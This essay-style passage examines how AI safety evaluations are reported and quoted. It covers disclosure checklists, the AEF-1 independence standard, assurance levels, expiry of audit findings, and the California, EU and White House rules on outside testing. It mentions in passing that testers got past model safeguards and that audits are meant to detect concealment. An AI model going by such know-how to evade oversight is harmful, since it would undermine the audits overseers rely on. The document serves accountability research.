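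*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry department (ISED) in a related series by network members, is more useful to readers. It asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and method, the exact system tested, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest. It also asks for confidence intervals in almost all reports. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

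### Which limits the checklists expose

All these checklists would help a reader see what a review examined and what question it answered, and most would also show a good deal about the effort involved. They differ much more on date and selection. The table leaves out NIST AI 800-2, which is still a draft.

| Checklist | Object, question and effort | Date | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit cards | All three | What would make the findings obsolete, and whether evaluators will repeat the test | Who chose and paid the evaluators, and conflicts of interest |
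| STREAM | All three, for one kind of test | Predictions of near-future performance | Disagreements about the results |
| Evaluation Cards | As far as others have published them | Whether the model or benchmark is out of date, if someone supplies this | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score |
| OpenAI's playbook | All three | No expiry | Nothing |
| ISED's guidance | All three, with less on effort | No expiry | Conflicts of interest |
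| International network's guidance | All three | Version numbers, but no expiry | Nothing |

Audit cards cover the most, including the information that the 20 reports most often lacked. But an audit card describes only one evaluation. If Larkfield commissioned three reviews and published the best, that review's card could be complete and accurate without revealing the other two. Other proposals, such as AEF-1 and the AI Assurance Levels, deal more directly with the terms on which evaluators work.

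A checklist also depends on honest answers. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have no way to verify what an evaluator discloses. ISED adds that overly rigid templates could encourage gaming. A developer could, for example, learn to fill every box with vague text.

### Dangerous details and unread reports

Publishing everything about an evaluation could help attackers. A list of questions about weapons might partly explain how to make them, and a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would let others do the same. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test useless.

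The checklists mostly handle hazardous details sensibly. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. Reed and colleagues propose publishing one sample question with the pathogen's name removed. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer withhold hazardous details if it gives them to an independent third party and includes that party's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust the third party, much as they have to trust METR about the evidence Anthropic redacted, but they at least know someone outside the company has seen the withheld details.

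The risk of helping someone build a weapon also doesn't explain most of the gaps. Reports scored lowest on disclosing who chose and paid the evaluators and what access and time the evaluators had, and almost none of that information would help anyone build a weapon. Developers may have commercial reasons to keep some of it confidential, but those are usually a weaker justification.

The other common objection is that longer reports go unread. Two of the experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said policymakers often read evaluation reports only at a high level, because they lack time and technical knowledge. Writing the extra material also takes time that small evaluators may not have, and a team with 15 days to test a model might reasonably prefer to spend them testing.

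A report can be useful even if only a few people read it closely, because journalists can pass on details that a developer's summary omits. They did this with METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Ghosh and colleagues address this by giving readers a plain-language summary by default, with technical details available on request. The summary explains what a benchmark measures, who it is for and its main caveat. If the settings are missing, the reader sees "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Their interviewees liked this approach, and one called the time saved "huge". Nobody has yet tested systematically whether it helps people interpret results correctly, and the experiments on accountants' wording suggest that some readers would still misinterpret them.

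The most important limits don't take much space in any case. Larkfield's testers could have put all five at the top of their report in fewer than 70 words:

> Larkfield chose and paid two testers, who spent ten working days trying to make version 2.1 reveal another patient's records through the public chat window. They found nothing serious. They did not test the link to the hospital's database or the accuracy of the answers. This result no longer applies once Larkfield changes the model or connects it to new data. Larkfield has commissioned no other reviews.

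A hospital manager could read this in half a minute and know what to ask next. But the checklists apply to evaluators' and developers' reports, so Larkfield could follow any of them and still put only "Independently tested for safety" on its sales page.

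## Rules on independence, expiry and quotation for AI evaluations

A developer could fill in every checklist honestly and still pick a friendly evaluator, cite a result that no longer applies, or reduce a careful report to one flattering sentence. Evaluators have written rules on their own independence, and researchers have proposed that findings should expire when a system changes. Rules on how a developer may quote a review have received much less attention.

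### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve organisations that study or evaluate AI. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the Forum's first standard, AEF-1, to 4 December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an independent third-party evaluation and includes a checklist for evaluators to report whether they met them.

SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons, belongs to the Forum and helped write the standard. Its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* explains how SecureBio applies AEF-1 to its own work.

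| Subject | What SecureBio does | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Asks for a version close to the one customers will get, and another without safety filters or safety training; says publicly if its access was insufficient | The developer can refuse |
| Conflicts of interest | Takes money for its costs from some companies and not from others, discloses which, and never lets payment depend on results | The developer decides whether to invite SecureBio back |
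| Control of analysis | Chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions | The developer reads the report before publication and could press for milder wording |
| Disclosure | States the tests, tools, settings, versions and period of access | Many readers see only the developer's summary |
| Redaction | Withholds hazardous details and protected business information, and states whether this materially affects its conclusions | The developer identifies what is confidential |

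SecureBio's rules give developers "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". METR had less protection when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. SecureBio's rule is hard to check because it depends on the developer's motive, and the same number can be both a trade secret and an unfavorable finding. SecureBio's promise to say whether the redactions affect its conclusions is more useful to readers.

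### Publishing beside the developer

SecureBio also goes further than AEF-1. Where public disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, "to avoid our findings being taken out of context". It did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example.

The earlier cases suggest that it is worth having evaluators publish their own findings and correct their clients' descriptions of them. METR published its own post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and journalists got the range of estimates that OpenAI's summary had left out from that post. HireVue's auditor and the body that tested Evolv's scanner did not publicly correct their clients' descriptions, so outsiders had to.

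The practice has some limits. SecureBio decides when disclosure is appropriate, which is reasonable for an organisation that handles information about pathogens but makes a missing statement hard to interpret. It promises to publish corrections of its own errors but doesn't mention correcting a developer's. A separate statement also mainly helps people who look for it, as a journalist probably would, and won't reach a customer who reads only the launch announcement.

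### Gaps in the conflict rules

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. One question on the checklist is whether any of the evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the developer last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no.

In one real case Bak-Coleman cites, a METR evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the assessment that METR published in November, and METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR evidently did not hide the talks, but the standard's question did not cover them. Medical and scientific journals commonly ask about the recent past as well. *PNAS*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

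AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling its evaluator, but according to Bak-Coleman it does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a reader of an unfavourable report on OpenAI would want to know about the investment.

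These criticisms are mostly fair, and adding a look-back period would be an easy improvement. They show that evaluators have ties to developers, but not that those ties changed any result. METR's November assessment was less reassuring than Anthropic's own public statement. The field is small, and many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at a company that builds them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that former employees could do narrow technical work without leading the audit where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts.

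The hardest conflict of interest to remove is an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Brundage and colleagues accept that banning payment for good results isn't enough, because evaluators may still believe that future access depends on what they write. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund that frontier AI companies would pay into. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding. Either could reduce evaluators' financial dependence on developers. But money is only part of the problem, since METR already refuses payment and still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

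In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which sets out stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. These evaluators should keep full editorial control and have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. A large consultancy such as Accenture might struggle to meet the second condition. The Forum also asks for openness about the terms of each evaluation, including the access evaluators had. The document is an open letter, and companies are free to ignore it.

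### Four levels of assurance

AEF-1 sets a minimum, so a ten-day evaluation and a six-month one can both meet it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far they can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can catch | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; the model through an API, and some private information about it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Most of what the company tells them |
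| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to models, internal records, interviews across departments | Negligence; favourable results picked from many; practice that differs from policy | That the areas they sampled are typical and the company isn't deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large training runs that the company didn't disclose | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
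| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; surprise inspections and checks on the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks |

The AAL scale shows what kind of error each audit could have missed. An AAL-1 auditor can't rule out abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal, and can't detect intentional concealment at all. AAL-2 auditors check that the model they examined is the one customers are using, which would have settled the argument over whether o3's test version matched the released one.

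Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "the peak of current practices in AI". When they surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary API user, tests were one-off, and few reviewers looked at how the company was run. They counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, though they admit that an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other professions. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and considered AAL-4 infeasible with present technology.

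Practice has advanced since then, but unevenly. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about eleven weeks and drew on interviews and internal data, which are features of AAL-2. But METR did not try the unreleased models itself, which even an AAL-1 auditor would normally do. Because each level combines time, access and method, a single number isn't enough to describe a review that is strong on one and weak on another. A report on an assessment like METR's would have to give these details as well as the level.

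Higher-level audits also cost much more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and could gain from more auditing. The proposal is still useful, partly because it is so clear about what the cheaper audits miss.

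### When a finding lapses

Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings expire. The auditor would state the conditions a finding depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it, and define which changes are large enough to require a new review. After such a change, the finding would not count as current until someone had reviewed the change. An oversight body could run a public tracker showing each company's auditor and recent conclusions, so buyers could check whether a finding was still current.

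Under such a rule, the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol might have triggered a review of METR's June evaluation. HireVue's 2020 audit would probably have expired years before the company quoted it in its 2026 guide.

Deciding what counts as a big enough change is difficult, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled it for AI. Small changes are a particular problem because they add up. Nine updates that each had a 1% chance of adding a serious flaw would raise the chance of a flaw from 24% back to 30%, where it stood before the first Larkfield review. An expiry rule should therefore include a final date or a maximum number of updates, as well as a list of major changes.

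A lapsed finding is still some evidence. Buyers who see that a finding has lapsed should ask what has changed and should not assume the system is unsafe.

Frequent updates create another problem. If an audit takes three weeks and the developer changes its model every two weeks, a strict expiry rule would cancel the finding before the auditors had written it up. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine a company's management once or twice a year and each major release separately, while software monitors the model's daily behaviour. This seems workable for a company with a few large models, but a small firm such as Larkfield could hardly afford it.

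### A level can become a badge

An audit's AAL describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusion rather than rating safety. A developer could accurately print "AAL-2 audited" on its launch page even if the auditors had concluded with moderate confidence that its safeguards were poor. Many readers would take the label as a safety rating, and it wouldn't show them which dangers the auditors had considered.

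The names of assurance levels may not help readers much. "Limited assurance" comes from accounting, and in one experiment investors responded better to it than to the higher level, "reasonable assurance". A number from one to four is probably clearer, because readers can see that one is the bottom of the scale. But they might assume that an AAL-2 audit is halfway to certainty.

Brundage and colleagues recognise that companies may aim for the label instead of the safety it should represent. They recommend an oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of US listed companies, that could withdraw auditors' credentials. They also want a standard public summary that keeps the scope, level and conclusions together. If the company writes its own summary, the auditor would attest that it is fair.

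That attestation is the closest these proposals come to a rule on quotation, and it would have helped with OpenAI's summary of METR's work. But it covers only the audit summary, so a company could publish a fair summary and still make a misleading statement about the audit elsewhere.

### What existing rules require

California, the European Union and the White House have each addressed outside testing of frontier models, but none has settled what a developer may say about that testing.

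| Rule or agreement | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part | Who counts as an outside evaluator, and whether the summary must link to the evaluator's own report |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it arrange independent outside evaluations of their riskiest models, with exceptions | What access is "appropriate", and how a company may describe the results at launch |
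| White House accord of September 2026, with deadlines agreed in early December | Six companies hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must finish |

SB 53 comes closest to regulating claims. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. A launch announcement that exaggerated an outside test for such risks could fall under this ban. However, the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a developer might well argue that "independent experts tested our model" was both. The ban also doesn't cover ordinary harms, because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as roughly one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.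 An exaggerated safety claim about leaks of hospital bills would fall under general consumer law.

The EU code is voluntary, but following it is one way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026), companies with potentially high-risk models are supposed to give outside evaluators free access under the code. Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. They send evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office where confidentiality allows, but the public may get only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

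The EU has done more to define its own access to AI models than to define outside evaluators' access. In April, the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) commented on draft rules that would let the European Commission inspect a model's weights and hosting infrastructure with as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission could then check an evaluator's conclusion and compare it with what the company told the public, though the code doesn't require it to make that comparison.

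The White House accord set no dates when six companies signed it in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed in early December to hire external auditors by the end of the year. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. The companies have until 31 January, a month after the hiring deadline, to put minimum internal standards in place for their technical safety controls.

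In the ISO/IEC sense, an auditor checks something against requirements set beforehand. On 1 January, the six companies could truthfully announce that each has an external safety auditor, before some of the standards exist and possibly before any auditor has examined a model. Readers could easily take this to mean that each company has passed an audit.

### Duties for the developer who quotes a review

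AEF-1 mainly governs how evaluators behave, although developers usually write the sentences that mislead people. Contracts between evaluators and developers could govern how developers describe the results publicly, but proposals for such contracts tend to concentrate on other matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), for example, lists four areas that an agreement should cover in particular: access, information security, independence and conflicts of interest, and legal protection.

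Other fields have rules that could also apply to AI evaluations, such as the US ban on presenting a medical device's clearance as official approval. Four duties would address most of the misreadings in the earlier cases.

**Link to the full report.** A developer that mentions an outside review should link directly to the evaluator's own document, or to the fullest public version. HireVue's 2025 statement sent readers to a press release instead. A link is easy to add but, as Kelp's page of audits showed, weak on its own because most people won't follow it.

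Anyone who mentions a review should state in the same sentence which version the evaluators tested and when. This would have exposed the age of HireVue's audit and prevented confusion between the two models called GPT-5.6 Sol. If the released version is different from the one tested, the developer should say so.

**Public descriptions of an evaluation should use wording the evaluator has agreed to.** Under this rule, ORCAA could have objected when HireVue described the audited case as "representative". The parties should agree on the wording before testing begins, leaving a blank for the result, because an evaluator has little time or bargaining power on launch day. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. TRUSTe itself supplied the false description that its clients published, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back might accept something vague.

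**Developers should disclose reviews that they commissioned but did not publish.** Otherwise, a developer can follow the other three rules and still show only its best result. In the earlier example with three reviews, a clean report is of almost no use to a reader if Larkfield was free to hide the others. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their methods before seeing the results, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. A public register could also record that a review had begun, so that readers would notice if no report followed.

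The register would need to define a review clearly, or developers could call the unpublished ones "informal research". Developers would also have to disclose reviews that ended early. Otherwise, a company could keep a worrying finding off the register by cancelling the contract as soon as the evaluators found it.

### A launch sentence, rewritten

Suppose an invented developer, Northmere, is about to release a model called Heron 4. It asks Calder Lab, an invented nonprofit, to find out whether the model can break into company networks. Two testers spend ten days on an early version, build 31, and it fails to break into any of 12 simulated networks. Northmere then trains the model further and releases build 38. It has also commissioned a review of whether Heron 4 helps people make weapons, which it hasn't published. On launch day it announces:

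> Independent experts at Calder Lab put Heron 4 through rigorous safety testing before launch and found no dangerous capabilities.

Northmere could defend almost every word, because Calder is independent, the testers are experts, and they found nothing dangerous. But a reader will take "Heron 4" to mean the released model and "no dangerous capabilities" to include weapons. The reader also can't tell from "rigorous" that the work took ten days, and has no reason to suspect that a second review exists.

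A statement of exactly 60 words can include all five limits:

> Northmere chose Calder Lab, which took no payment, to test whether Heron 4 could break into company networks. Over the ten days ending 12 March, two testers tried build 31 on 12 simulated networks, and it broke into none of them. They did not test the released build or check for any other danger. Northmere has not published a second review it commissioned. The full report is below.

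The reader learns that two people spent ten days testing whether build 31 can break into networks, and that the review is dated 12 March. The reader also learns who chose the evaluator and that another review exists. A buyer could then ask Northmere what changed between the two builds and what the other review found.

Sixty words still leave out details that belong in the full report, such as whether the testers had a version of the model without safety restrictions and how much a result from 12 networks can prove. A model able to break into 22% of such networks would fail on all 12 about one time in 20.

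If Northmere has room for only one sentence, it could write, "In Calder Lab's ten-day March test, an early build of Heron 4 broke into none of 12 simulated company networks." This leaves out the information about selection, but it is much more accurate than the original and only one word longer. Lack of space therefore doesn't explain the misleading version, which is simply more impressive than the accurate one.

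### What these duties could cost

A developer that can't use a review in its marketing may decide not to commission one. That would be a loss, because reviews find flaws even when advertising overstates what they show. If 30 of 100 companies like Larkfield have a serious flaw, the earlier figures imply that reviewers would find about eight of those flaws. That number would fall to about six if the new duties led a representative quarter of the companies to stop commissioning reviews.

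The loss would be smaller if the duties applied only to developers that advertise a review. A company could still hire testers privately, fix what they found and say nothing. But if it told customers about any outside review of a product, it would have to disclose the others. Some developers would stay silent, so the public would hear about fewer evaluations, but buyers could give more weight to those that companies did mention.

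Evaluators that insisted on approving the launch sentence could also lose access, because a developer might give the work to one that didn't. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, describes practices that its members use for outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the developers a good deal of choice. Members of the AI Evaluator Forum would be safer if they insisted on the same clause together, and safer still if a law required it of every developer.

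Approving the wording might also expose evaluators to legal claims. The FTC held TRUSTe responsible for language its clients published, and an evaluator that approved a misleading sentence might face a similar complaint. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors could refuse to examine the riskiest systems because their liability could far exceed their fees. They suggest legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established practice. If such protection also covered agreed wording, it should exclude evaluators who approve a claim they know is misleading.
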